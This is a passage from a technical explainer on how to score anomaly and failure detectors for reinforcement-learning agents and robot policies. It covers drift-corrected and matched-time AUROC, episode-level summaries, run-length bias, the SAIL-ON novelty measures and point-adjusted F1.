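2. Label the steps from $t^*$ onwards "anomalous", although nothing happened at $t^*$.
3. Compute AUROC with these false labels.

A detector whose scores don't drift should have a null AUROC of about 0.5. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues found a null AUROC of 0.812 for Lyapunov divergence and between 0.637 and 0.675 for five other detectors, including PEDM. The density detector had a null AUROC of 0.376, so its clean scores tend to fall over an episode. Within-episode AUROC puts this detector at a disadvantage because a fault has to offset that fall before it can raise the score.

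The benchmark uses the null result to correct the original, or raw, AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{adj}} = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ \text{AUROC}_{\text{raw}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{null}} + 0.5)\big).$$

The outer functions keep the result between 0 and 1. The subtraction treats drift and fault as additive contributions, which can't be right near the top of the scale. A detector that separates the steps perfectly has a raw AUROC of 1. If its null AUROC is 0.7, the formula reduces its score to 0.8, even if the fault alone would have allowed perfect separation. Mittag and colleagues describe the adjusted figure as a diagnostic for drift and do not offer it as a standard substitute for AUROC.

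### Comparing with the clean twin

*Matched-time AUROC* replaces the clean items. The positives are still the scores after onset, but the negatives are the clean twin's scores from the same time steps. If $z_i$ is a score from the perturbed episode and $z'_j$ one from its twin, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{matched}} = \Pr(z_i > z'_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(z_i = z'_j), \qquad i, j \ge t^*,$$

with $i$ and $j$ drawn at random from the steps after onset. Both groups come from the same part of the episode, so a detector can't gain from the difference between early and late steps.

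In the ten-step episode from the first section, the scores before the onset at step 6 were 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose its clean twin has the same scores up to that point and then continues as follows:

| Step | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed episode | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Clean twin | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The four calculations give very different results:

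| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within-episode AUROC | Perturbed episode, after onset against before | 20.5/24 = 0.854 |
| Null AUROC | Clean twin, after onset against before | 20/24 = 0.833 |
| Null-adjusted AUROC | 0.854 − 0.833 + 0.5 | 0.521 |
| Matched-time AUROC | Perturbed episode against clean twin, both after onset | 10/16 = 0.625 |

Nearly all of the apparent success came from drift. The matched-time AUROC is still lower than one might expect, given that the perturbed score is higher than the twin's at three of the four steps and equal at the other. This is because $i$ and $j$ need not be the same step. For example, the perturbed score at step 7 is also compared with the twin's higher scores at steps 8 and 9. If clean scores climb evenly from 0 to 10 after the onset and a fault adds 1 to every score, the perturbed score is higher than the twin's at every step, but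 the matched-time AUROC is only about 0.60. Matching the time steps removes the unfair advantage from drift, but drift still spreads out the scores in both groups.

This would explain why correcting for drift inside the detector still helps in the ACTI study. At the middle severity, judging each score against its normal value at that time step raised ACTI's matched-time AUROC by 0.009. To remove the spread from the measure as well, an experimenter could report the share of steps at which the perturbed score is higher than the twin's score at the same step, counting ties as half. In the ten-step example, that share is 0.875.

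In OOD-RL-Bench, the choice of measure completely changes the standing of one detector:

| Detector | Within-episode | Null | Null-adjusted | Matched-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.935 | 0.675 | 0.760 | 0.874 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.901 | 0.812 | 0.589 | 0.539 |

The null-adjusted column applies the formula to the averages in the table. On within-episode AUROC, Lyapunov divergence is only 0.034 behind PEDM, which has the best matched-time average in the benchmark. With matched times, the gap grows to 0.335 and Lyapunov divergence is close to chance. PEDM's AUROC falls much less. Its null-adjusted score is well below its matched-time score, which would be expected if the subtraction is too harsh on strong detectors.

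### Fifteen detectors and an apparent gain

The ACTI study repeated the null test on its fifteen detectors. Eight, including PEDM, CUSUM and ACTI, separated the false labels significantly on clean data. The other seven, including STI (the version of ACTI without actions), ensemble disagreement and the two DEXTER variants, did not. But ensemble disagreement had a null AUROC of 0.669 in OOD-RL-Bench, so drift seems to depend on the policy and the environment as well as on the detector.

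ACTI's failure is surprising because the detector already corrects for the normal course of an episode, by subtracting the clean average at each time step and dividing by the clean standard deviation. However, its score is the absolute value of the result, and the average of that still depends on the shape of the distribution. If occasional large deviations account for most of the spread at some steps, the average score there is lower, even though the standard deviation is the same. This may be enough to produce a small but detectable drift. Statistical significance also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the count of eight may include detectors whose drift hardly matters.

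Mittag and colleagues also report a pilot with one policy and within-episode scoring, in which taking the agent's actions into account seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09. In the main study, with matched times and ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.010 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.011).

Both the scoring and the number of policies changed between the pilot and the main study, so comparing the two studies can't show how much of the drop came from each change. The single policy may have been unusual. The null test gives some reason to suspect the scoring, because ACTI separates the false labels and STI doesn't. If ACTI's clean scores rise over the episode, within-episode scoring would favour it over STI even without a fault. Computing both measures for all ten policies would show how much each change contributed.

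### The block-swap check

A measure that removes drift might also remove genuine detections. To check this, Mittag and colleagues tested whether the matched-time results could have arisen by chance:

1. Divide the steps after onset into blocks of 25.
2. Within each block, shuffle the "clean" and "anomalous" labels between the perturbed episode and its twin, leaving the scores where they are.
3. Recompute the matched-time AUROC, averaged over policies and environments.
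4. Repeat 1,000 times and count how often, $k$, the shuffled result is at least as high as the real one.
5. Take $p = (1+k)/1001$.

If a detector's scores carry no information about the fault, it should do about as well with shuffled labels as with the real ones. All fifteen detectors did better with the real labels, even after a correction for multiple tests. Mittag and colleagues conclude that their protocol filters out drift without discarding genuine signal.

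A detector can pass this test with a low AUROC, though. Lyapunov divergence passed with an average matched-time AUROC of 0.630, and it scored 0.439 in Breakout, which is worse than chance. The blocks are barely longer than the 20 steps over which ACTI averages its scores, so neighbouring blocks are still related. Shuffling them separately probably makes the chance results vary too little, which makes the test too easy to pass. Swapping the labels of whole episodes would be stricter. That probably wouldn't change the result for ACTI, which averages 0.958, but it might for the weakest detectors.

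### Limits of matched-time scoring

Every perturbed episode needs a matching clean episode. For sensor faults that an experimenter adds to a recording, the match is the unedited recording, so the method would also work with logs from a real robot. For live faults, the experimenter has to run the same episode with and without the fault from the same random seed, which is practical only in a simulator. Mittag and colleagues acknowledge that all six environments in the ACTI study are simulated and that the study doesn't cover real sensor noise or worn hardware. On a real machine, an experimenter could compare the perturbed run with the same time steps of several separate clean runs, which would control for the time step but not for differences in how each run began.

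After a live fault, the twin is also no longer a like-for-like comparison. Suppose a fault slows the lander's descent, so it touches down at step 350 while its twin touches down at step 300. If a detector's scores are normally high in the air and low on the ground, the 50 extra steps in the air will raise its matched-time AUROC, even though those scores are normal for a lander in flight.

Mittag and colleagues reply that they match episodes by time, not by state, and deliberately include the later consequences of the fault. This is reasonable if the aim is to notice that something has gone wrong. But the density detector, which has no model of how actions affect the lander, has the best matched-time AUROC on the stuck actuator, at 0.919. Mittag and colleagues attribute its success to the unusual positions the lander reaches after the fault, and they warn against reading the result as a diagnosis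 of the actuator. Edited recordings don't have this problem, and they account for three of the four perturbations in the ACTI study's headline averages.

In deployment there is no twin. Mittag and colleagues answer that matched-time scoring evaluates detectors and is not itself a detector, and that practical use also requires threshold calibration, delay analysis and false-alarm monitoring. The operator must still handle the drift that the measure removes, because a constant threshold must be above the highest normal scores.

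### Pooling steps or averaging episodes

With several test episodes, a researcher can put all the steps into one pool and compute a single AUROC, or compute one for each episode and average them. OOD-RL-Bench averages. The description of the tests in *DEEDEE* leaves open which method Aljaafari and colleagues used. The choice can reverse the order of two detectors, as in this example with two short episodes:

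| Detector | Episode 1: clean, anomalous | Episode 2: clean, anomalous | Average AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2 and 3, 4 | 11, 12 and 13, 14 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Q | 1, 2 and 2, 3 | 1, 2 and 2, 3 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Detector P separates the steps perfectly within each episode, but its scores are 10 points higher throughout episode 2. A threshold of 2.5 works perfectly in episode 1 but raises the alarm at every step of episode 2. Averaging AUROC over episodes hides this problem because it effectively allows each episode its own threshold. An operator who has to set one threshold in advance would learn more from the pooled AUROC.

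Pooling can also give a high AUROC to a detector that doesn't react to the fault at all. Suppose a detector scores every step 10 in one ten-step episode with nine anomalous steps, and 0 in another with one anomalous step. The AUROC within each episode is 0.5, but the pooled AUROC is 0.90 because most anomalous steps happen to be in the high-scoring episode. If onsets are random, they are just as likely to be mostly in the low-scoring episode, so these effects tend to cancel out over many episodes. With robot failures they may not, since an awkward starting position could cause both high scores and an early failure.

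Pooling also gives more weight to episodes with more steps, so one 1,000-step episode can outweigh nine 100-step episodes, whereas averaging counts every episode equally, even one whose onset leaves only five anomalous steps. Suppose a detector's scores look like those of clean steps for ten steps after the onset, while its window fills up, and are then higher than every clean score. On 200-step episodes with random onsets at least five steps from either end, as in the tests by Nasvytis and colleagues, this detector would have an average AUROC of about 0.91 and a pooled AUROC of about 0.95.

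Even for a single episode, AUROC depends on how long the experimenter keeps recording. If a detector needs 20 steps to react and is perfect afterwards, its AUROC is:

| Steps in episode | Onset | Steps after onset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 470 | 30 | 0.667 |
| 500 | 166 | 334 | 0.970 |
| 1,000 | 333 | 667 | 0.985 |

The delay is 20 steps every time, and the longer recordings only add easy steps at the end. An AUROC of 0.97 from one benchmark is therefore comparable with 0.97 from another only if the recordings continue for about as long after the onset.

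### What counts as one observation?

Treating the steps of an episode as independent makes error bars too narrow. In OOD-RL-Bench's null result for Lyapunov divergence, the AUROC of 0.812 has a 95% interval from 0.761 to 0.865, or about ±0.05. Mittag and colleagues computed this interval with an *episode bootstrap*, which draws whole episodes at random with replacement, recomputes the average and repeats this many times. The usual formula for independent scores, applied to the 10,000 steps of the twenty episodes, would give about ±0.008, an interval roughly six times too narrow.

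For matched-time AUROC, the bootstrap has to draw each perturbed episode together with its twin. Drawing them separately would discard the pairing.

Resampling episodes shows only how much the result might vary in further episodes of the same policy. To estimate how much it might vary with newly trained policies, the ACTI study resamples its ten policies within each environment. The resulting intervals differ greatly in width between environments. ACTI's matched-time AUROC is 0.934 on LunarLander (interval 0.920 to 0.952) and 0.988 on Humanoid (interval 0.987 to 0.989).

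These intervals still describe only the six environments in the study. ACTI's average lead over PEDM across all six is 0.041, with an interval from 0.037 to 0.044, but the lead ranges from 0.007 on Humanoid to 0.104 on Breakout. A standard calculation that treats the six environments as the sample gives an interval from about 0.004 to 0.078. They are not a random sample of tasks, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests the size of the lead on a seventh environment would be hard to predict.

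Aljaafari and colleagues give no intervals for DEEDEE, and it beats DEXTER by as little as 0.79 to 0.77. In the null test of Lyapunov divergence, AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.122 between episodes. If it varied as much in their experiments, an average over 100 episodes would be uncertain by about ±0.024. Comparing the two detectors episode by episode could reduce that uncertainty, since both would face the same easy and hard episodes.

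## What changes when whole episodes are scored?

Many decisions concern a whole episode, such as whether a robot's run will fail, whether a technician should review the recording, or whether a machine is fit for another run. To score a detector on such decisions, a researcher gives each episode one label and reduces its anomaly scores to one number, the *summary score*. The choice of summary can affect the result as much as the choice of detector.

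### Four ways to summarise an episode

| Summary of $z_0, \dots, z_{T-1}$ | Suits scores that | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum, $\max_t z_t$ | spike briefly | One stray high score decides the result |
| Mean, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_t$ | rise moderately and stay up | A late onset dilutes the rise |
| Last value, $z_{T-1}$ | are still high at the end | A signal that fades counts for nothing |
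| Cumulative sum, $\sum_t z_t$ | rise moderately and stay up | Positive scores add up to more in a longer episode |

If a fault raises the score by 1 over the last ten of an episode's 100 steps, the episode's mean score rises by only 0.1. The maximum score isn't diluted this way, but it depends on a single step. A common compromise is to add up the scores in a short sliding window and take the largest sum. In the FIPER study, Römer and colleagues compared this with using each step's score alone under a per-step threshold. The single-step method raised alarms only slightly earlier, and it flagged most of the successful runs.

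### Episode-level AUROC

*Episode-level AUROC* compares the summary scores of anomalous and clean episodes instead of the scores of single steps. It can rank detectors in the opposite order from per-step AUROC.

Suppose the onset is at step 50 of 100. Detector A's scores are independent standard normal noise that shifts up by one standard deviation after the onset. Detector B's score is zero at every step of every episode, except for one spike after the onset. Per step, A has an AUROC of $\Phi(1/\sqrt2) = 0.76$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. B's spike scores higher than every clean step, but its other 49 anomalous steps only tie with them, so its AUROC is $(1 + 49 \times 0.5)/50 = 0.51$.

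| Scoring | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Per step | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Episode maximum | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Episode mean or sum | 0.9998 | 1.00 |
| Last value | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Scored by maximum, B is perfect. A isn't, because a clean episode gives its noise 100 chances to produce an extreme value. The mean averages out most of that noise and brings A almost level. B's perfect mean depends on its having no noise at all. With standard normal noise at every step and a spike of height 5, B would still reach about 0.99 by maximum but only 0.64 by mean. (The last row assumes that the spike doesn't fall on the final step.)

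An episode's maximum score reaches the threshold exactly when the alarm goes off at least once, so the ROC curve of the maxima plots the share of anomalous episodes with an alarm against the per-episode false alarm rate. An alarm at any time counts, even before the onset, as under Agia's rule. The stricter rule of Huang and colleagues, which ignores alarms before the onset in failed runs, would change the chance level of AUROC. In the 100-step example, a detector that outputs pure noise would have 50 chances to raise an alarm in an anomalous episode and 100 in a clean one, so its AUROC would be 1/3.

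An episode-level AUROC does not measure when alarms occur. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, compared two monitors that read a robot policy's internal activity. One used the full activity, and the other used features extracted from it that correspond to nameable facts such as "gripper closing next". For the policy π0.5 in simulation, their episode-level AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.988 and 0.991. But the full-activity monitor's median alarm came 25 steps after the failure began, while the other's came 10 steps after. For another policy, OpenVLA, between 29% and 38% of the full-activity monitor's alarms on two sets of tasks came before the failure began.

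### Balanced accuracy

Once a threshold is fixed, each episode is either flagged or not. Plain accuracy is misleading when failures are rare: if 90% of runs succeed, a detector that never alarms is right 90% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* averages the two rates instead,

$$\text{BalAcc} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}),$$

where TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of successful runs left unflagged. Always alarming and never alarming both earn 0.5.

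Because balanced accuracy is an average, it can hide the fact that one detector catches more failures while another raises fewer false alarms. In a 2026 study of instruction-following robots, Römer and colleagues detect failures by measuring how much separately fine-tuned copies of a policy disagree about the next movement. This score had a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for logpZO, the best competing method. It left 81% of successful runs unflagged, while logpZO left 58%. These figures imply that it flagged about 63% of failed runs and logpZO about 70%. Its whole advantage came from fewer false alarms, so an operator who considers a missed failure much worse than an unnecessary stop might still prefer logpZO.

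### Longer runs have higher maxima

All this assumes that clean and anomalous episodes are equally long. In robot tests they usually aren't, because a successful run ends when the robot reaches the goal and a failed one continues to the time limit.

If every score is independent noise from one distribution, the highest of all the scores in two runs is equally likely to be any of them. For a failed run with $m$ scores and a successful one with $n$,

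$$\Pr(\text{failed run has the higher maximum}) = \frac{m}{m+n}.$$

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, recorded 500 runs on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. The policy planned its next batch of actions a median of 13 times in successful runs and 28 times in failed ones. With those lengths, if each episode were scored by its highest step score, pure noise would have an AUROC of 28/41, or 0.68. A sum of positive scores would have a higher AUROC, and Li and colleagues found that the number of plans alone had an AUROC of 1.000.

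They also scored four genuine failure signals, using each signal's highest value in the run. They then repeated the calculation using only the first five plans, and every run had at least that many.

| Signal | Whole run | First five plans |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between actions planned from reworded instructions | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Disagreement between actions planned from slightly altered images | 0.959 | 0.444 |
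| Disagreement after adding noise inside the network | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Inconsistency between successive plans | 1.000 | 0.629 |
| Number of plans | 1.000 | 0.5 (all equal) |

Two signals that looked perfect over the whole run were indistinguishable from chance over the first five plans. Only 14 of the 500 runs failed, so these intervals are wide and a weak signal could have gone unnoticed. Another 500 runs had an extra mug on the table, and 51 of them failed. Over the first five plans in this second set, the reworded instructions scored 0.600 (interval 0.512 to 0.683), and the other three signals scored between 0.509 and 0.524.

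Cumulative scores are especially sensitive to episode length. In the FIPER study, Römer and colleagues found that adding up scores from the start of each run could improve accuracy but made detection much later. Accuracy improved most on tasks where failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones, and they concluded that this method identified failures mainly by their length.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests on a real robot, an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. If that made failed runs shorter than successful ones, the maximum score over a run would tend to be higher for the successful runs.

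### Comparing runs of equal length

The simplest correction is to score only an opening window that every run completes, as Li and colleagues did. The window must have the same number of steps in every run. *ActProbe* (2026), a failure detector that reads only the policy's planned actions, uses the maximum over the first quarter of each run. If that means a quarter of the run's own length, the ratio of 28 to 13 is unchanged and noise still scores 0.68. Such a window also can't be identified while the robot is moving, because the run's final length isn't yet known.

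A fixed scoring window misses whatever happens after it ends. Ahmed and colleagues scored two simulated two-armed tasks on opening frames chosen so that length alone gave an AUROC of 0.50. In the first task, the arm has to click a bell. Failing arms never reached it, so the failure was visible early, and the monitor with named features scored 0.72. In the second task, two arms lift a pot, and most failures came after both had grasped it, beyond the scored frames. The monitor with named features scored 0.58 and the full-activity monitor scored 0.60, but these scores are weak evidence of how either would do on the later part of the task.

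Li and colleagues avoid this limit with a method from survival analysis. At each planning step $t$, they consider only the runs still going, called the *risk set*, and compute an AUROC for how well the scores up to $t$ separate runs that will fail from runs that will succeed. All the runs in a risk set have lasted equally long, so elapsed time can't separate them. The method follows the same principle as matched-time AUROC, but compares runs with each other instead of with a clean twin.

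In the runs with the extra mug, the reworded instructions gave an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.62 at each of the first seven plans, while the other signals were at chance. The others rose above chance from about the eighth plan, and by the twelfth, noise inside the network and inconsistency between plans had reached 0.70 to 0.79, higher than the reworded instructions. A single AUROC for the run would not have shown this change. The early advantage is small, though, and Li and colleagues did not correct for testing four signals at seven steps. The late figures come from 85 to 175 runs, in which slow successes are over-represented because the quick ones have already finished.

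A clock is also a useful detector to compare against. Ahmed and colleagues tested one that raised an alarm once a run had lasted longer than 95% of the successful runs. Its alarm came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 steps for their monitor. A clock can match or beat a real monitor on AUROC when whole runs are scored, but it can only raise an alarm after most successful runs would have finished.

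### Copying an episode's label to its steps

Robot datasets usually record only whether each run succeeded. Researchers who need a label for every step often give each step its run's label, so every step of a failed run counts as a failure, even those where the robot was still working normally.

The size of the error depends on how much of the run the failure occupies. In Ahmed and colleagues' data, 64% to 66% of the frames in failed OpenVLA runs came after the onset. On the real robot, where the operator intervened, the share was 9% to 14%, so copying the run's label to every frame would mislabel about nine frames in ten.

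Copied labels put a ceiling on per-step AUROC. Suppose a detector scores every truly failing step above all normal ones and can't distinguish normal steps in failed runs from normal steps in successful runs. If a share $q$ of the steps in failed runs are truly failing, its AUROC against the copied labels is

$$q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \frac{1+q}{2}.$$

This flawless detector scores 0.83 when $q$ = 0.65 and 0.55 when $q$ = 0.10. A detector that gave every step of a failed run a high score, perhaps because it responded to a difficult starting position, would score 1.0.

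Copying an episode's label to each of its steps is more defensible in training than in testing. A detector trained on copied labels learns how often runs that pass through a given situation end in failure. That is a reasonable target for predicting the outcome but the wrong one for finding the onset, because a normal step in a difficult task gets a high score. Ahmed and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding the steps before the onset in failed runs from the training data.

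### FailureSpot

*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) reports both per-step and per-episode scores for the same runs. Three policies each attempted each of LIBERO's ten long tasks 50 times. π0 succeeded in 81.4% of its 500 runs, π0-FAST in 61.4% and OpenVLA in 53.8%.

Ma and colleagues went through each run frame by frame and marked the step at which the robot first clearly deviated from the task, for example by missing an object, getting stuck or moving about aimlessly. In a failed run, every step from then on counts as failing. If the robot recovered and finished the task, only the steps between deviation and recovery count as failing, and the run as a whole is labelled "success". An alarm during such a deviation is therefore correct when steps are scored but a false alarm when whole runs are scored.

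Three tasks provided the training data, and the other seven served only for testing. The FailureSpot detector is a small network that reads the policy's internal state. It learns in two stages:

1. It trains on an automatic signal that is high when successive plans conflict or the planned movements are large. This needs no human labels.
2. Ma and colleagues select the runs on which the detector is least certain, annotate their steps, and train it further on those labels.

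The annotation budget was 15% of the runs, which is about 14 runs if the total covers only the training runs, or about 22 if it covers all runs of the three tasks. The table gives AUROC on the seven unseen tasks, averaged over three random seeds. MLP and LSTM are both neural networks, but only the LSTM has a memory of earlier steps.

| Detector | Labels used in training | π0: run | π0: step | π0-FAST: run | π0-FAST: step | OpenVLA: run | OpenVLA: step |
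|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | Run | 0.677 | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.819 | 0.545 | 0.647 |
| SAFE-LSTM | Run | 0.632 | 0.700 | 0.734 | 0.652 | 0.572 | 0.677 |
| logpZO | Run | 0.673 | 0.698 | 0.811 | 0.745 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| ActProbe | Run | 0.695 | 0.554 | – | – | 0.585 | 0.646 |
| STAC, single-sample version | None | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.733 | 0.839 | – | – |
| Plain MLP | Step | 0.586 | 0.618 | 0.795 | 0.786 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
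| Plain LSTM | Step | 0.639 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.479 | 0.450 |
| FailureSpot-MLP | Automatic, then step | 0.818 | 0.905 | 0.826 | 0.858 | 0.503 | 0.630 |
| FailureSpot-LSTM | Automatic, then step | 0.786 | 0.843 | 0.783 | 0.844 | 0.561 | 0.665 |

FailureSpot leads clearly on π0 and narrowly on π0-FAST. On OpenVLA, it leads per step only when the tasks used in training are included, and its two versions then score about 0.75. On unseen tasks, SAFE-LSTM scores slightly higher per step, and FailureSpot-MLP performs at chance when whole runs are scored. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because OpenVLA plans one action at a time, which leaves no overlapping plans to compare.

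They attribute the weakness of earlier detectors to copied labels, but their table only partly supports this. SAFE, which copies each run's label to every step, beats the plain network of the same type in four of the six per-step comparisons on unseen tasks. The plain networks have correct labels, but for far fewer runs, so having more labels often helped more than having only correct ones.

A closer test replaces the automatic signal in the first stage with copied labels and leaves the second stage unchanged. FailureSpot's per-step AUROC, averaged over seen and unseen tasks, then falls by 0.03 to 0.12, so copied labels work less well than the automatic signal in this role. But the automatic signal can't replace human labels. On π0, a detector trained on it alone averages a per-step AUROC of 0.34 to 0.42, worse than chance. Ma and colleagues observe that π0 often fails by repeating the same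 unsuccessful grasp, which makes its successive plans unusually consistent. This consistency may explain the below-chance scores.

They don't state how they reduce a run's scores to one number. If that number depended on run length, it would reveal much about whether the run failed, as it did in Li and colleagues' tests. The run-level results suggest that length contributed little, since none exceeds 0.91 even on seen tasks. Step number can also inflate per-step results. Suppose successful runs have 13 steps, failed runs have 28, the two are equally common, and every failure begins at step 10. A detector that reported only the step number would have a pooled per-step AUROC of 0.98. The comparison includes no such baseline, so it's unclear how much of the per-step results comes from failures occurring late in the run.

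Ma and colleagues also evaluated alarm decisions, using time-varying thresholds set from successful runs at 15 nominal false alarm rates from 2% to 90%. For each rate, they plotted balanced accuracy over steps against the average time of the first alarm in failed runs. At FailureSpot's most accurate setting, the first alarm came on average shortly before the average annotated onset. They consider this ideal because it leaves time to intervene.

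Early and late alarms can cancel out in these averages, as they can in signed timing errors. The distribution of the gaps between alarm and onset within each run would show whether they did. Balanced accuracy over steps also penalises the early warning that Ma and colleagues want, because every alarm step before the onset counts as a false positive.

### When novelty arrives between episodes

Some changes begin between episodes. A robot may find different objects on the table one morning, or a game may have a new rule from the next round on. The natural unit of time is then the episode, and a test is a sequence of episodes.

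The US military research agency DARPA used this design in SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes the programme's aim as developing AI systems that act appropriately in situations their designers did not foresee. A *trial* starts with normal tasks and switches at an unannounced point to novel ones, which continue until the end. The agent reports when it believes the novelty has appeared.

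*NovPhy* (2023), a set of physics puzzles based on the game Angry Birds, gives exact definitions of the programme's measures. For trial $i$ of $N$, let $FP_i$ be the number of normal tasks that the agent wrongly flags and $TP_i$ the number of novel tasks that it correctly flags. A trial is *correctly detected* if the agent flags at least one novel task and no normal ones. The share of such trials is

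$$\text{CDT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{FP_i = 0 \text{ and } TP_i > 0\}.$$

The *detection delay* is an average over the correctly detected trials only,

$$\text{DD} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{CDT}}}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}} d_i,$$

where $N_{\text{CDT}}$ is their number and $d_i$ counts the novel tasks up to and including the one where the agent reports the novelty. The best possible delay is therefore 1, not 0. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) adopts the same pair for a combat simulation and calls the delay the average number of instances to detect novelty.

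CDT is strict about false alarms. One wrongly flagged task ruins the trial, however promptly the agent reports the real change later. The measure consequently depends on how many normal tasks come first. In NovPhy's tests of software agents, a trial has 1 to 40 normal tasks followed by 40 novel ones. If every number from 1 to 40 is equally likely, an agent that always spots the novelty at once but wrongly flags 5% of normal tasks, independently, has a CDT of

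$$\frac{1}{40}\sum_{k=1}^{40} 0.95^k = 0.41.$$

NovPhy's 47 human players had only one to four normal tasks per trial. The same agent would score 0.88 under those conditions. The players' CDT was close to 1 for almost all novelties, which is impressive but can't be compared with an agent's score in the longer trials. They usually reported the change in the first novel task, but took longer when they had to interact with objects to notice it, such as when objects had become magnetic.

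Chance-level CDT is also higher than one might expect. In the longer trials, an agent that flags 3% of all tasks at random gets through the normal tasks without a false alarm 57% of the time and flags at least one novel task 70% of the time, which gives it a CDT of about 0.40. Its delay of 16 or 17 tasks reveals that it is guessing.

An agent can also detect few changes and still perform well. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes a Monopoly agent that an independent evaluator tested in trials of 100 games. In one hard novelty category, the agent detected only 32% of the changes but won 81.6% of its games, more than the 76.5% it won without novelty. In another, it detected 48% of the changes and won 28.9% of its games. An undetected change may be harmless or even helpful, but CDT still counts it as a miss.

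Counting in episodes removes the problem of correlated steps, but it also discards everything that happens within an episode. Alarms on the third move and the last move of the first changed game both have a delay of 1. That hardly matters in Monopoly, where losing a game does little harm. But if a lander's engine sticks between flights, an alarm at the end of the first faulty flight may come after the crash and still have a delay of 1, the best possible.

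## How do scores that combine accuracy and delay work?

Per-episode scores ignore when an alarm was raised, while per-step scores penalise a detector that raises one correct alarm and then raises no more. A single alarm at the onset step may be all an operator needs, but it covers only one of the 334 anomalous steps in an OOD-RL-Bench episode, so its per-step recall is 0.3%. Researchers who monitor web services, factories and spacecraft often instead treat a run of consecutive anomalous steps as one *interval* and score how well the alarms match it. In an injected-perturbation test, the interval lasts from the onset to the end of the episode.

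Many interval scores are versions of *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

F1 is close to zero if either of the two is, and 1 only if both are.

### Point adjustment

*Point adjustment*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, changes the detector's output before computing F1. If the alarm is on at any step of an anomalous interval, every step of that interval counts as detected. Alarms outside anomalous intervals are unchanged, so each false alarm step still counts as one false positive. The reason for the adjustment, according to *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is that a single alert is often enough to make somebody investigate.

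The adjustment can change a score greatly. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) gives an example with one short alarm inside a long anomaly and another outside it, where the ordinary F1 is 0.17 and the point-adjusted F1 is 0.95. A ten-step anomaly with one alarm step inside and one outside produces these figures.

It also rewards chance. If a detector raises alarms at random on a share $p$ of steps, it hits an interval of $L$ steps with probability

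$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p$ = 1% and $L$ = 334, this probability is 96.5%. The detector correctly raises an alarm on about three steps per episode on average, but the adjustment credits it with all 334 in almost every episode. It averages fewer than two false alarm steps per episode, because only 166 steps precede the onset. Over many episodes, its F1 is 0.02 before the adjustment and 0.98 after it.

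Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, by theory and by experiment, that point adjustment can make random scores look like a state-of-the-art detector. According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), random scores had the highest point-adjusted F1 on most of the benchmark datasets tested and the lowest ordinary F1.

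Kim and colleagues also tested an untrained model, which *Graph Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2023) describes as a small autoencoder with random weights. It performed about as well as published detectors even without point adjustment. An untrained autoencoder reconstructs all inputs badly, and probably large ones worst, so it may have just flagged extreme readings. If so, a detector could easily find many of the benchmark anomalies without learning anything about normal behaviour.

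Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, *PA%K*, which makes the adjustment only if alarms cover at least K% of the interval. With K = 20, the random detector would need alarms on 67 of the interval's 334 steps, which practically never happens at a 1% alarm rate. But a detector that raises one prompt alarm and stops gets no adjustment either. Another rule makes the adjustment only if an alarm comes within the first $k$ steps of the interval. With $k$ = 10, a detector that raises random alarms on 1% of steps gets the adjustment 9.6% of the time. If the first alarm comes even one step past the limit, the whole interval counts as missed.

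Point adjustment is still in use. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) acknowledges that point adjustment can overestimate performance, and reports point-adjusted results alongside ordinary F1 and the area under the PA%K curve for K from 0 to 100.

### Segment precision and recall

*Segment* scores count intervals instead of steps. A true interval is detected if any alarm overlaps it, and an unbroken run of alarm steps is false if it overlaps no true interval. If $TP$ is the number of detected intervals, $FN$ the number of missed ones and $FP$ the number of false runs, then

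$$P_{\text{seg}} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R_{\text{seg}} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Several alarms in the same interval count as one detection, and delay does not affect the score. A false alarm counts once, however long it lasts. An alarm that starts before the onset is false unless it continues past the onset.

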